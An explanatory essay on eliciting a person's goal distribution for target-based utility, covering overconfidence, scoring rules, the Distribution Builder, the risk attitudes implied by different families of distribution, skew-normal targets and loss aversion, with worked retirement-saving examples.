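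An adviser does better to ask in two formats, perhaps quartiles and then counters on another day, and compare how the two curves rank the investments, as well as the curves themselves. If the curves differ but favour the same investment, she can leave the difference unresolved for now. If they favour different investments, she needs to discuss with the saver the amounts on which the two sets of answers disagree. O'Hagan concedes that no one can yet say which full protocol captures beliefs best, because the experiments would need many real experts and questions with known answers.

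### Ranges that are too narrow

When people state 95% ranges for unknown quantities, the true values should fall inside those ranges 95 times in 100. O'Hagan reports that in some studies they did so perhaps as few as 65 times in 100, a shortfall usually called overconfidence.

Part of the trouble may be that "95%" means little to people beyond "very likely". O'Hagan asked course participants about a taxi journey that a map service estimated at 33 minutes in usual traffic. He first asked some for a time they were 95% sure the trip would not exceed, and others for a time they were almost sure it would not exceed. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. He therefore prefers to describe uncertainty with quartiles or tertiles, which only require people to judge which ranges are equally likely.

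The saver's curve implies a 95% range from 304 to 696. The next table keeps the mean at 500 and widens the curve. Option C is the normally distributed investment with a mean of 550.

| Standard deviation of the target | Chance that the target is between 304 and 696 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.609 |
| 109 | 93% | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.606 |
| 200 | 67% | 0.540 | 0.575 | 0.579 |

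Raising the standard deviation from 100 to 200 changes the choice from A to B. A pays 20 more than the mean target, which was a fifth of a standard deviation and is now a tenth, so A's score drops by almost four points. B's score barely changes, because its good outcome becomes less likely to meet the target while its bad outcome becomes more likely to.

A standard deviation of 200 is plausible, since her stated 95% range would then have about the coverage that O'Hagan gives as the bad end of the evidence. Much less overconfidence would be enough to make A and B equal. They are level at a standard deviation of about 109, where her range would still contain the target 93% of the time.

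The loss is smaller than the reversal suggests. If the right standard deviation is 200 and she picks A, her probability of success is 3.5 percentage points lower than with B. If C is available she loses nothing, because C is the best of the three in every row. Her apparent attitude to risk changes more. For a normal target, absolute risk aversion is inversely proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation cuts it to a quarter. At 700 it falls from 0.02 to 0.005 per thousand euros. Someone who is too sure of her goal can therefore look four times as cautious as she really is for outcomes above the mean, and four times as reckless for outcomes below it.

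Describing a full distribution may not reduce people's overconfidence, even though it makes them consider all the possibilities. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) argue that earlier research suggesting it did had confounds that make the results hard to interpret. They ran ten studies without those confounds, in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences, and found that describing a full distribution usually did not reduce overconfidence. In seven studies, Campbell (2024), in *Elicitations of Confidence*, found that people who spread probability over all the answers at once gave their favourite answer a higher probability, on average, than people who first chose an answer and then rated their confidence in it.

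*More-Or-Less Elicitation* reports more promising results from having people make repeated more-or-less judgements instead of stating values directly. In four experiments comparing it with eight direct formats, this method greatly reduced overconfidence in ranges and produced more accurate best guesses. An adviser could adapt this by asking "Would you need more or less than this?" about a series of sums, starting from a different place each time.

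Stretching every declared curve by a fixed factor would be a mistake, though. *Wide of the mark* (2015) reports an experiment in which the distributions people gave were, on average, flatter than the true one. This contradicts the common assumption that people give ranges that are too narrow because their beliefs are too narrow. The error may arise when people turn a belief into a range, in which case stretching a curve built from counters would make the curve less accurate. The adviser can recalculate the ranking with a narrower and a wider curve to see whether the error could matter.

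### Paying for an honest answer

So far the saver has been trying to answer truthfully. When there is reason to doubt this, economists often pay people according to a *proper scoring rule*, under which a person expects to earn the most by reporting the probability she actually holds.

Take a sales director who thinks there is a 60% chance that a pump with a flow of 500 litres a minute will meet a customer's requirement. Her firm offers to pay her, in euros,

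100 × [1 − (e − r)²]

where r is the probability she reports, and e is 1 if the flow turns out to be enough and 0 if it does not. If her true belief is q, her expected payment is

100 × [1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²]

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is smallest when r = q. If q is 0.6, she earns 76 euros on average by reporting 0.6 and 67 by reporting 0.9. The square is essential because if the firm paid 100 × (1 − |e − r|) instead, she would earn 52 on average by reporting 0.6 and 60 by reporting 1, so she would claim to be certain. To cover the whole goal distribution, the firm can apply the squared rule at many different flows and add up the payments.

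The calculation assumes that she wants the highest average payment. If she is risk-averse over the payments, she will shift her report towards 50%, which is a problem when her attitude to risk is under study. Small payments reduce this problem. Paying her in lottery tickets for a single fixed prize also reduces it, because an expected-utility maximiser then cares only about her chance of winning.

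The firm also has to find out e. If the customer eventually publishes its requirement, the firm can score the director's whole distribution. If the customer only accepts or rejects one pump, the firm learns whether that pump's flow was enough and can score her probability at that flow alone. *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals* (2015) offers a simpler task, in which an expert states an interval and earns more the better it fits the actual outcome, but someone still has to observe that outcome.

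A private aspiration has no such outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi mention people whose goal is to be successful, few of whom know what combination of money, leisure and culture that would take. No later event establishes where the threshold was, so a payment can't be based on it. The retirement saver's case is somewhere in between. Rents and prices will be on public record, and an adviser could reward good forecasts of those. But only she can judge whether the money was enough for her, perhaps thirty years later, and a payment that depended on her judgment would give her a reason to misreport that as well.

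Payment can also change what people do. In experiments on self-confidence, subjects often guess their own rank in a task and earn a bonus for guessing correctly. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) points out that someone with little hope of coming top can do badly on purpose, predict last place and collect the bonus. A manager who earns a bonus for predicting a requirement that she helps to set has the same temptation. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, by Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, describes how people like betting on doing well and dislike betting on doing badly, whatever the money at stake. Such a person might place a goal too low because she enjoys betting that she will reach it.

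### People who gain from an easy goal

Bordley and LiCalzi assume, as they say is customary, that agents do not misrepresent their preferences or probabilities. This is reasonable for a saver talking to an adviser she trusts, but much less so for a manager whose bonus depends on meeting the goal she declares.

Suppose a division manager privately believes that her firm needs a profit of about 520 this year, with a standard deviation of 100. Under that distribution, option B has a 0.540 probability of meeting the need and option A has a 0.500 probability. If she declares a mean of 400 instead, the probabilities become 0.749 for B and 0.885 for A, so the firm chooses A, the option she believes is less likely to meet its need.

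The false declaration also looks like an attitude to risk. At a profit of 520, her honest curve is risk neutral, while the declared one has an absolute risk aversion of 0.012 per thousand euros. An analyst who believed the declaration would describe her as a cautious manager, when she only wanted a goal that was easy to meet. A department that exaggerates its needs to win a larger budget would look risk seeking for the same reason.

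A scoring rule is unlikely to stop her from lying, even if the firm later learns what profit it needed. At the level of 500, her honest probability is 42% and her declared one is 84%. Under the 100-euro rule above, that lie costs her about 18 euros on average, far less than any serious bonus. Payments large enough to match the bonus would be expensive, and her attitude to risk would matter again.

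Removing the reason for lying is easier. The firm can base the manager's bonus on something other than the declared goal, or get the goal from people who gain nothing by lowering it, such as the customer or the finance office that needs the profit. SHELF's first form has a space for declaring conflicts of interest, and facilitators ask experts to tie their judgements to the evidence in the dossier. A manager who declares 400 when the firm's debts and planned spending come to 520 would then have to explain the difference.

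## Distributions of wanted outcomes are not distributions of goals

The Distribution Builder, a program from research on retirement investing, elicits the probability distribution over wealth or income that a person would choose within a budget. At the end of their 2015 note, Bordley and colleagues recommend it as a user-friendly way to elicit the distribution of the target T, but the chosen distribution describes a preferred option X. An analyst can infer a value function from either distribution, though by different calculations.

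### What the program records

*The Distribution Builder* (Sharpe, Goldstein and Blythe, 2000) describes a screen with 64 small figures of people and several rows. Each row stands for a level of retirement income, as a percentage of income in the last year of work. The user drags the figures into the rows to build a pattern she would be happy to have apply to her own retirement. One figure represents her, but she can't tell which, so 16 figures in a row give her a one in four chance of that income.

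She would put every figure in the top row if she could, but her budget is limited. A meter shows what her pattern would cost under the cheapest investment strategy that delivers it, and the program accepts only patterns that use up the budget. In an example from Sharpe and his co-authors, she can afford to put all 64 figures in the 65% row, which corresponds to a risk-free account. If she moves four down to 35%, she can move twelve up to 200% and still have a little money left.

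She never states how much she needs. If she inherited money, she could afford a better pattern and would build one, even though living in her chosen town would cost the same.

The terms used in this research make the two kinds of distribution easy to confuse. *Rationalizing Investors Choice* (Bernard, Chen and Vanduffel, 2013) uses "target distribution" for the distribution of wealth that an investor aims to have. That distribution is an option in the sense used here.

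Hu and Simmons used a version of the screen to collect beliefs. The screen would also work for goals if an adviser removed the budget meter and changed the question. The adviser could tell the saver that each figure stands for an equally likely future and ask her to place it at the wealth that would be enough in that future.

### From prices to marginal utility

The analyst needs to know the prices the budget meter uses. A *state* is one way the market could turn out, and its *state price* is the cost today of one euro paid only in that state.

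Sharpe and colleagues work out these prices for a simple market. Over a year, one euro in a safe asset grows to 1.02, and one euro in stocks becomes 1.22 or 0.92 with equal probability. To receive one euro only if stocks rise, an investor borrows 3.01 and buys stocks for 3.33, so she pays about 0.327 herself. If stocks rise, hers are worth 4.07, and she has one euro left after repaying 3.07. If they fall, hers are worth 3.07, just enough to repay the loan. The same reasoning gives a price of 0.654, exactly twice as much, for a euro that arrives only if stocks fall.

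Two such years give four equally likely states, and the price of each is the product of its two yearly prices. The third column of the table shows what one investor would choose with a budget of 400. Wealth is again in thousands of euros.

| Market over two years | State price | Chosen wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Up, up | 0.107 | 936 |
| Up, down | 0.214 | 468 |
| Down, up | 0.214 | 468 |
| Down, down | 0.427 | 234 |

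To recover her value function, suppose there are N equally likely states with prices p₁ to p_N, and she chooses wealth w₁ to w_N to maximise her expected utility. An extra euro of budget spent on state i buys 1/pᵢ euros there. Each of those adds u′(wᵢ) to her value if the state occurs, which has probability 1/N. If the resulting gain, u′(wᵢ)/(N pᵢ), were larger in one state than in another, she could do better by moving money between them. At her best choice the gains are therefore equal, and

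u′(wᵢ) = k pᵢ

where k is the same for every state. Marginal utility at each chosen level of wealth is proportional to the price of the state in which she receives it.

In the table, the price doubles each time wealth halves, so her marginal utility does too. Logarithmic utility has this property because the slope of ln w is 1/w. Sharpe and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of price against the logarithm of wealth. If the plot is a straight line, *relative risk aversion*, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by wealth, is constant and equals the negative of the line's slope. Here, relative risk aversion is 1. Monin's *On a dynamic adaptation of the Distribution Builder approach to investment decisions* (2013) extends the method to continuous time, where the investor's chosen distribution, her initial wealth and market data together determine her implied attitude to risk.

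Knowing the slope at three points still leaves much of the curve undetermined. If u(234) is set to 0 and u(936) to 1, and the analyst assumes only that the curve is concave, u(468) can lie almost anywhere between one third and two thirds. The logarithm gives exactly one half, which would make her indifferent between a sure 468 and a coin toss between 234 and 936. Other curves that fit the table equally well make her prefer one or the other. Bernard and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of equally likely states, every concave value function with the right slope at each chosen outcome explains the choice.

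### Using the chosen distribution as a goal

In the standard market model of finance, the stock's value is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal curve. Bernard and colleagues show that an investor who chooses lognormal wealth in this market acts as if she had constant relative risk aversion of

θ√T / Σ

where T is here the number of years, Σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of her wealth, and θ is the stock's expected return above the safe rate, divided by its volatility. When the ratio is 1, her value function is logarithmic.

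Suppose the horizon is four years and stocks are expected to return three percentage points a year more than the safe rate, with an annual volatility of 20%. Then θ is 0.15 and θ√T is 0.3. With a safe rate of 2% and about 441 to invest, a logarithmic investor chooses lognormal wealth with a median of 500 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale.

The density of this curve peaks at about 457. Bordley and colleagues correctly attribute an S-shaped value function to a lognormal target, so an analyst who mistook this curve for her goal distribution would conclude that she is risk seeking below 457 and risk averse above it, although her value function is actually concave everywhere.

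The mistake would lead to bad advice. To a logarithmic investor, a coin toss between 250 and 450 is worth about 335 for certain. The analyst's curve values it at about 383, which is more than its average. If she could have 370 for sure instead, he would wrongly advise her to toss the coin. Above the peak, his curve correctly shows that she is risk averse, but by the wrong amount. At 700, it makes her nearly five times as risk averse as she is.

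No proper goal distribution could represent her preferences over all positive amounts, because the logarithm is unbounded. On a range from 200 to 1,000, the goal density that matches her preferences is proportional to 1/x. It is five times as high at 200 as at 1,000 and has no peak in between.

The two distributions differ even more for a person who cares only about meeting a goal. Browne (1997), in *Reaching Goals by a Deadline*, shows that maximising the chance of reaching a fixed level of wealth by a deadline amounts to buying a digital option, a contract that pays a set sum or nothing. In the four-state market, a saver who has 267 and needs exactly 500 can afford 500 in the three cheapest states and nothing in the fourth. An analyst who used her choice as a goal distribution would report that she sees a one in four chance of needing no money.

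The saver with the normal target, which has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, does something similar. If she has 400 to invest, the safe asset would leave her with 416, which gives her a 20% chance of success. Her best plan raises that chance to about 75%. It pays 771 if the market rises twice, 744 if it rises once, and nothing if it falls twice. The distribution she chooses therefore has three quarters of its probability near 750 and none near 500, the mean of her target.

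The price rule correctly recovers the relative height of her target density at 744 and 771. The state in which she gets 744 costs twice as much as the one in which she gets 771, and the density is twice as high at 744. But the analyst learns almost nothing from her choice about the shape of the density below 744, where her target lies with a probability of more than 99% and where answers to the goal question provide their evidence.

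### What people have chosen

The 2015 note took its retirement example from two studies that used the Distribution Builder and applied the price rule. An early survey by the program's first author, *Individual Risk and Return Preferences* (Sharpe, 2001), had replaced the 64 figures with 100 markers, each standing for one per cent. It collected 66 usable responses, mostly through the staff of a financial company.

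Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe (2008), in *Choosing Outcomes versus Choosing Products*, recruited 152 American adults who had been saving for retirement for 5 to 30 years. Each built two distributions. A year later, 158 people, some of them from a sister experiment, built two more.

The researchers told participants beforehand that 75% of pre-retirement income was a typical goal and highlighted that row on the screen. Participants could also get that income without risk. In 55% of the retirement distributions, the 75% row held the most markers. In the sister experiment, where the risk-free level was 60% but the researchers still recommended 75%, the combined distribution had peaks at both levels. An analyst who interpreted such a peak as the income a person most likely needs would largely be measuring the influence of the experimenters' instructions and the safe return.

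Median relative risk aversion across all the retirement distributions was 6.1. In the market Sharpe assumed, someone with a value of about 2.1 would hold only stocks, while someone at 6.1 would hold roughly a third of her money in them. The straight-line plot fitted most people's data well.

Goldstein and colleagues estimated loss aversion from markers piled up on the 75% row. If a person wants the same income in states with different prices, her marginal utility must take several values at that income, so her value function has a kink there. The median estimate was 1.8, where 1 means no loss aversion. They call the estimate rough because each row covers a range of incomes and because someone who simply dislikes risk also piles up markers. They also had to leave out 50 of the 620 distributions because those 50 had no marker below the 75% row.

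The estimates drifted with practice. Median risk aversion rose from 4.3 in the first distribution to 8.3 in the fourth. The correlation between a person's two results in one session was 0.70 in the first year and 0.80 in the second, but only 0.43 between years. This drift fits the view of Goldstein and colleagues, who doubt that people have an ideal distribution of retirement income in mind and think the program helps them form a preference.

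Their calculation also assumes that people weight outcomes by their actual probabilities. If they don't, the price is proportional to marginal utility multiplied by a decision weight, and one distribution is not enough to separate the two. For example, an investor whose value function is the square root of wealth would also make the choice in the four-state table if she gave the worst state twice the weight of the best state, and each middle state 1.41 times the weight of the best state.

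A second set of prices distinguishes these two investors. If the prices were in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9 instead of 1 : 2 : 4, the logarithmic investor's best outcome would be nine times her worst, and the other investor's best would be about twenty times the worst. Donkers, Lourenço and colleagues (2013) use this idea in *Using Preferred Outcome Distributions to Estimate Value and Probability Weighting Functions*. Each person builds one distribution when average returns are high and another when they are low. A marker of a given rank has the same decision weight both times, so the weight cancels when the analyst divides one price equation by the other. This leaves the ratio of marginal utilities, and the analyst does not have to assume a shape for the value function or the probability weighting function.

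Donkers and colleagues tried this with 137 students, each with an imaginary 1,000 euros to invest, and paid one randomly chosen student a real prize from one of her own distributions. On average, value functions were nearly straight for low payoffs and concave for high ones. Of the individual functions, 31% were concave, 17% close to linear, 16% S-shaped around 1,000 euros, 10% convex and 6% inverse S-shaped. They could not classify the rest.

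About 77% of the students weighted the best outcomes below their probability and the worst outcomes above it. An analyst with only one distribution from each student would have mistaken this pessimism for curvature of the value function. Some of the risk aversion in the 2008 study may also come from pessimistic weighting.

### Several explanations for one choice

Even without distorted probabilities, a chosen distribution may not reveal the shape of the value function. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of wealth, and a better chance for some level. Bernard and colleagues consider any agent who never prefers a dominated option and who cares only about the probabilities of her final wealth. They show that, with a continuum of states, a concave value function can explain whatever she chooses. If F is the cumulative distribution of her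 chosen wealth, the function's slope at wealth x is the price level, per unit of probability, that a fraction F(x) of the states exceed. This works because she takes her lowest wealth in the most expensive states.

This function is unique up to scale and origin, but only among concave functions. The theorem covers agents who follow quite different theories, including cumulative prospect theory, under which agents can be risk seeking over losses. It also covers target-oriented agents with an independent target, since an option that dominates another can't have a lower success probability.

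A finite version holds when the states are equally likely, so it applies to the saver with the normal target. A second investor could have a value function that is concave everywhere, with a slope that declines gently up to 744, drops to half its 744 level by 771, and at zero is less than twice its 744 level. This investor would choose 771, 744, 744 and nothing, as the saver does. But the saver prefers a coin toss between 300 and 500 to a sure 400, because the toss gives her a 26% chance of success instead of 16%, while the second investor prefers the sure 400.

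The all-or-nothing choice has at least three explanations. One is Browne's fixed goal, whose value function is a step. Another is Yaari's dual theory, in which people treat money as equally useful at every level but distort probabilities. Bernard and colleagues show that some pessimists under this theory also want a set sum in the cheaper states and nothing in the others. The third explanation, also from Bernard and colleagues, is a concave value function that rises in a straight line to that sum and is flat beyond it.

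One answer in the Distribution Builder can't settle such cases. The program automatically assigns the highest wealth to the cheapest states, and Bernard and colleagues show that a concave value function can explain every choice arranged that way, so a single submission can't count against expected utility. Outside the program, people sometimes arrange their wealth differently. For instance, they buy protection against a market crash when a cheaper contract has the same probabilities but pays at other times. That may be sensible for someone who would need the money most in a crash, but it means she cares about more than the distribution of her wealth.

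An adviser who suspects that a client is pursuing a goal could learn more from a choice between states with unequal probabilities than from a screen of equally likely markers. In an example from Bernard and colleagues, one state has probability 1/3 and the other 2/3. A euro costs 0.25 in the less likely state and 0.75 in the likelier one, and the budget is 1. An agent who wants the largest sum she can count on with probability 2/3 buys 1.33 in the likelier state and nothing in the other. For the same money she could have 1.33 in the less likely state and 0.89 in the likelier one, and every agent with an increasing concave value function prefers that. A saver with a fixed goal of 1.33 would still choose the first plan, because it raises her chance of reaching the goal from 1/3 to 2/3.

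## Which families of distribution suit which attitudes to risk

A saver's answers give her adviser a few points on her goal distribution. The adviser usually fits a standard family of distributions to draw the curve between and beyond those points. Choosing a family also means choosing an attitude to risk, because absolute risk aversion is −g′(x)/g(x) and each family has its own formula for that ratio. Two families can both fit the saver's answers closely and still imply different preferences over gambles she wasn't asked about.

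### Six standard families

In the table, Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The exponential and Pareto targets have a minimum value a, so no outcome below a can meet them.

| Family | u(x) | −g′(x)/g(x) | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from a to b | (x − a)/(b − a) | 0 | Risk neutral within the range |
| Exponential, rate λ | 1 − e^(−λ(x − a)) | λ | Constant absolute risk aversion |
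| Normal, mean μ, standard deviation σ | Φ((x − μ)/σ) | (x − μ)/σ² | S-shaped, with risk aversion rising in a straight line above the mean |
| Logistic, centre μ, scale s | 1/(1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s)) | (2u(x) − 1)/s | S-shaped, with risk aversion levelling off at 1/s |
| Lognormal, median m, standard deviation σ on the log scale | Φ(ln(x/m)/σ) | (1 + ln(x/m)/σ²)/x | S-shaped, with risk aversion that rises and later falls |
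| Pareto, tail exponent α | 1 − (a/x)^α | (α + 1)/x | Constant relative risk aversion of α + 1 |

Bordley and colleagues suggest the uniform target for risk-neutral agents, who would maximise average wealth. This works only if every outcome falls within the target's range. Suppose a saver's target is uniform from 300 to 700, in thousands of euros. A coin toss between 350 and 900 averages 625, but she values it the same as a certain 525, because she values 900 no more than 700.

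The exponential target is recommended for agents whose risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth. Learning that a sum is not enough never changes how much more such an agent expects to need. If the mean target is 100 above the floor, she expects to need another 100, whatever the sum was. The drawback is that the most likely target is the floor itself. With a floor of zero and a mean of 500, she would give a sum of 200 a 33% chance of being enough, which is hard to believe if she wants a flat in a particular town and has checked prices there.

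The normal target has the opposite difficulty, because its risk aversion keeps rising as wealth grows, while economists usually expect people to mind a gamble of fixed size less as they get richer. But it does make future preferences simple to forecast. Bordley and LiCalzi suppose that the centre of a normal target drifts at random, which adds the same amount to the target's variance each year. If the saver's standard deviation is 100 now and each year's drift has a standard deviation of 30, the variance after ten years is 19,000 instead of 10,000. Seen from today, her risk aversion at 700 will then be about 0.011 per thousand euros instead of 0.020. A standard utility analysis would assume that her utility curve stays the same.

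Convenience also matters, since some of Berhold's pairings have short formulas for the certainty equivalent. If the target is exponential from zero with rate λ, an exponentially distributed option with mean M has a certainty equivalent of ln(1 + λM)/λ. If the target and the option both have mean 500, that is about 347.

### The upper tail and large gains

The next table applies all six families, each with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, to the saver's two options: A, the sure 520, and B, the coin toss between 400 and 700.

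| Target | Score of A | Score of B | Absolute risk aversion at 600 | Absolute risk aversion at 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.558 | 0.606 | 0 | None (u is flat) |
| Exponential | 0.699 | 0.475 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Normal | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| Logistic | 0.590 | 0.557 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Lognormal | 0.617 | 0.558 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Pareto | 0.736 | 0.478 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

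The mean and standard deviation of the goal are not enough to determine which option the saver prefers, because B is ahead by about five percentage points under the uniform target and A is ahead by 26 under the Pareto target.

All the families except the uniform give almost the same risk aversion at 600, but at 1,200 the normal gives about twelve times as much as the Pareto. A coin toss between 1,100 and 1,300 is worth the same as a certain 1,172 under the Pareto target, 1,157 under the exponential and 1,111 under the normal.

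These differences come from the upper tail, because absolute risk aversion, −g′/g, is the proportional rate at which the density falls. For large gains, absolute risk aversion is constant under the exponential and approaches a constant under the logistic. It keeps rising under the normal, and it declines in proportion to 1/x under the Pareto, whose density falls as a power of x.

Azzalini and Regoli (2010), in *Some properties of skew-symmetric distributions*, list this rate for several symmetric densities, including the Subbotin family and Student's t. The Subbotin density is proportional to e^(−|z|^k/k), where z is the distance from the centre in units of scale. Above the centre, its risk aversion is proportional to z^(k − 1), so k = 1 makes it constant and k = 2 gives the normal. Student's t with n degrees of freedom gives an S-shaped value function, as the normal does, but has power tails.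 Its risk aversion is (n + 1)z/(n + z²) per unit of scale, which peaks at z = √n and then falls. Far above the centre, relative risk aversion approaches n + 1, as in a Pareto with exponent n. An analyst who wants an S-shaped value function without risk aversion that keeps growing can therefore use Student's t.

The lognormal is in between. Its absolute risk aversion peaks at about 2.7 times its mode (the most likely target) and then declines slowly, while its relative risk aversion keeps rising. For the lognormal in the table, the peak is at 1,281.

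For a Pareto target with exponent α, relative risk aversion is α + 1, which is always above one because α must be positive. Relative risk aversion of exactly one gives logarithmic utility, which has no proper goal distribution over all positive amounts. The mean target is finite only if α is above one, so it is infinite when relative risk aversion is two or less. Goldstein and colleagues estimated a median relative risk aversion of 6.1 from people's chosen retirement distributions, which would correspond to an exponent of 5.1 and a 3% chance that the target is more than twice the floor.

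A bounded range of outcomes removes this restriction, because the area under any power of x is then finite. Castagnoli and Li Calzi use such bounded versions to explain constant risk attitudes. Densities that keep their shape when shifted along the scale give constant absolute risk attitude, and those that keep their shape when the unit changes give constant relative risk attitude. Bayesians use both kinds to represent a lack of information, the first about a quantity's location and the second about its scale. On this reading, constant risk aversion suits an agent who has little idea where her threshold lies. It suits the retirement saver less well, since she can roughly estimate her threshold from her rent figures.

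The tail matters little to the saver as long as her options pay between 400 and 700, but it matters a good deal to someone whose options all lie far above the probable target. An adviser can get some evidence about it by asking, "Suppose 600 turned out not to be enough. How much would you then expect to need? What if 1,200 were not enough?" With the targets in the table, the normal distribution implies answers of about 653 and 1,214, the exponential 700 and 1,300, and the Pareto 718 and 1,435. People may find the second question strange, but they can probably say whether the shortfall would be small, the same as before, or proportional to the sum.

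### The skew-normal proposal

Bordley and colleagues wanted one family that would cover everyone, and proposed the skew-normal. They build the target as

T = ξ + ω(δ|Z₁| + √(1 − δ²) Z₂)

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal quantities, ξ sets the location, ω sets the scale and δ lies between −1 and 1. The saver could read Z₂ as ordinary uncertainty about prices, which can go either way, and |Z₁| as the cost of future care, which can only add to her needs. In that case δ is positive and the distribution has a longer tail on the high side. With δ = 0 it is normal.

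They claim that varying δ is enough to fit any agent's risk profile. They say that when δ is 1 or −1, the target is half-normal, so its distribution function is strictly concave and the agent is risk-averse.

When δ = 1, the target is ξ + ω|Z₁|. Its density is highest at ξ and falls from there, so u is concave above ξ, so it represents risk aversion in that range. With ξ = 500 and ω = 100, a sure 600 scores 0.683 and a coin toss between 500 and 700 scores 0.477.

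For δ = −1 the target is ξ − ω|Z₁|. Its density rises up to ξ and is zero beyond, so u is convex up to ξ. With the same ξ and ω, a sure 400 scores 0.317 and a coin toss between 300 and 500 scores 0.523. This agent is risk-seeking whenever no outcome exceeds 500. The note gives the same formula for δ = 1 and δ = −1, but it is correct only for δ = 1.

The claim to fit any agent fails between the ends as well. *Bayesian nonparametric location-scale-shape mixtures* (2013), a statistical paper that uses the same construction, gives the density as

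g(x) = (2/ω) φ(z) Φ(λz), with z = (x − ξ)/ω and λ = δ/√(1 − δ²)

where φ is the standard normal density. Following Azzalini and Regoli, one can take logarithms and differentiate the two factors separately, which gives

−g′(x)/g(x) = (1/ω) [z − λφ(λz)/Φ(λz)]

The first term is the normal's rising risk aversion, and the second is the correction for skew. *A Generalization of the Skew-Normal Distribution* (2011) notes that the logarithm of this density is concave, which means that −g′/g never falls as x increases. No value of δ can therefore produce an agent who becomes less averse to a fixed gamble as she gets richer. Constant absolute risk aversion and exact risk neutrality are also impossible, because the first term always rises and the correction never offsets it. An analyst could approximate them over a short range with a very wide curve centred far away, but that curve would put most of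 the probability where the saver does not think her target lies.

*Targetting Kollo Skewness with Random Orthogonal Matrix Simulation* (2020) shows that the usual skewness coefficient of a skew-normal stays between −0.995 and 0.995. An exponential has a skewness of 2, and a lognormal exceeds 0.995 once its standard deviation on the log scale is above about 0.31. A retirement target with a serious risk of expensive care could easily be more skewed than a skew-normal allows.

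The skew-normal is a sensible choice for a bell-shaped goal with moderate skew. Its three parameters are harder to interpret than they look, because changing δ also changes the mode, the mean and the spread. A handful of answers may also give a poor estimate of δ.

### Which skew produces loss aversion

The literature conflicts on whether loss aversion goes with a positive or a negative skew. Castagnoli and Li Calzi argued in 1996 that people who think in terms of changes put the peak of their benchmark at or near their current wealth. Someone with little money can't lose much more than she has, so her benchmark stretches further up than down, and they took this positive skew to explain why value functions are steeper for losses. They also suspected an experimental bias, since the subjects are usually students. Bordley and LiCalzi repeated the claim in 2000 with a lognormal target whose mode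 is the status quo. The 2015 note makes the same claim in its general discussion, but in its passage on the skew-normal, loss aversion requires a negative δ, and therefore a negative skew.

LiCalzi's condition requires the density at any distance below the mode to be higher than at the same distance above it, at least up to some limit. Where this holds, a loss measured from the mode changes value more than an equal gain does, because the change in value is the density added up over the distance moved.

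A lognormal target fails this test at every distance. One can rewrite its density as

g(x) ∝ exp(−[ln(x/mode)]² / 2σ²)

so its height depends only on the ratio of x to the mode. In ratio terms a fall is always a bigger move than a rise of the same number of euros. Halving a sum takes it further, on this scale, than adding half as much again. The density is therefore lower below the mode than at the same distance above it, and gains from the mode count for more than equal losses.

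The result changes if the reference point is elsewhere. A lognormal whose logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 has a mode of 0.78, a median of 1 and a mean of 1.13, by the formulas in *A new life of Pearson's skewness* (Kovchegov, 2020). The table shows how a change of 0.3 from each of these points affects the probability of success.

| Reference point | Loss of value from a fall of 0.3 | Gain in value from a rise of 0.3 | Loss divided by gain |
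|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.238 | 0.252 | 0.95 |
| Median | 0.262 | 0.200 | 1.31 |
| Mean | 0.241 | 0.165 | 1.46 |

If one unit is 500,000 euros, the three reference points are about 389,000, 500,000 and 567,000 euros, and the change is 150,000 euros.

The density falls above the mode, so when the reference point is above the mode, levels just below the reference point are likelier targets than levels just above it. For this family, LiCalzi's inequality holds for every change smaller than √(r² − mode²), where r is the reference point. This limit is 0.63 when r is the median and 0.82 when r is the mean. Kovchegov's proofs imply the same pattern for bell-shaped gamma distributions, which also have a long right tail. At every distance from the mode, their density is higher above the mode than below it, but around the median it is higher on the lower side, up to some distance.

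The skew-normal behaves in the same way. At δ = 1 the mode is ξ and no target lies below it, so a loss from the mode does not reduce value. At δ = −1 no target lies above the mode, so a gain from it adds no value. For δ between −1 and 0, the distribution satisfies LiCalzi's condition at the mode. If the reference point is the mode, the note's skew-normal passage therefore has the right sign and its lognormal remark has the wrong one.

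Part of the confusion may arise because the note introduces t as the expected value of the goal, then uses it as the reference point where the value function turns from convex to concave. That turn happens at the mode, which generally differs from the mean when the target is skewed. Using the mean as the reference point would restore the lognormal's loss aversion, but it would also make the saver risk averse about small losses, because the curve is concave between the mode and the mean. No single reference point gives a lognormal target both the S-shape and loss aversion, whereas a target with a negative skew-normal δ has both at its mode.

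Even at the mode, the sign of the skew doesn't determine whether a loss outweighs an equal gain. One of LiCalzi's sketches, for a student who starts from a low endowment and has great expectations, has a long right tail but still meets his condition because the density drops sharply just above the mode. Suppose her target density peaks at 500, with a 20% chance that the target is between 300 and 400, 40% between 400 and 500, 20% between 500 and 600, 8% between 600 and 700, and the remaining 12% spread evenly up to 1,300. The distribution is positively skewed, but a fall of 100 from the peak lowers her chance of meeting the target by 40 percentage points, while a rise of 100 increases it by only 20.

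Whether a declared goal implies loss aversion therefore depends on the reference point, which the goal distribution doesn't specify. As long as the distribution doesn't change, the choice of reference point affects only the description, and the saver ranks her options the same way whether an analyst measures from 389 or from 567. The reference point affects predictions when the curve moves with it, for instance if her target rises each time she gets richer. Finding out where people's reference points lie, and whether they move, requires experiments on choices.

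### Kinks and two-piece densities

Loss aversion has several definitions, and a goal distribution can satisfy one but not another. *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) reviews them. Kahneman and Tversky compare the value of a loss with that of an equal gain. Wakker and Tversky compare the slopes of the value function at equal distances from the reference point, which is LiCalzi's condition expressed in terms of utility. Earlier estimates of loss aversion ranged from 1.43 to 4.8, but Abdellaoui and colleagues warn that they are hard to compare, partly because the studies used different definitions.

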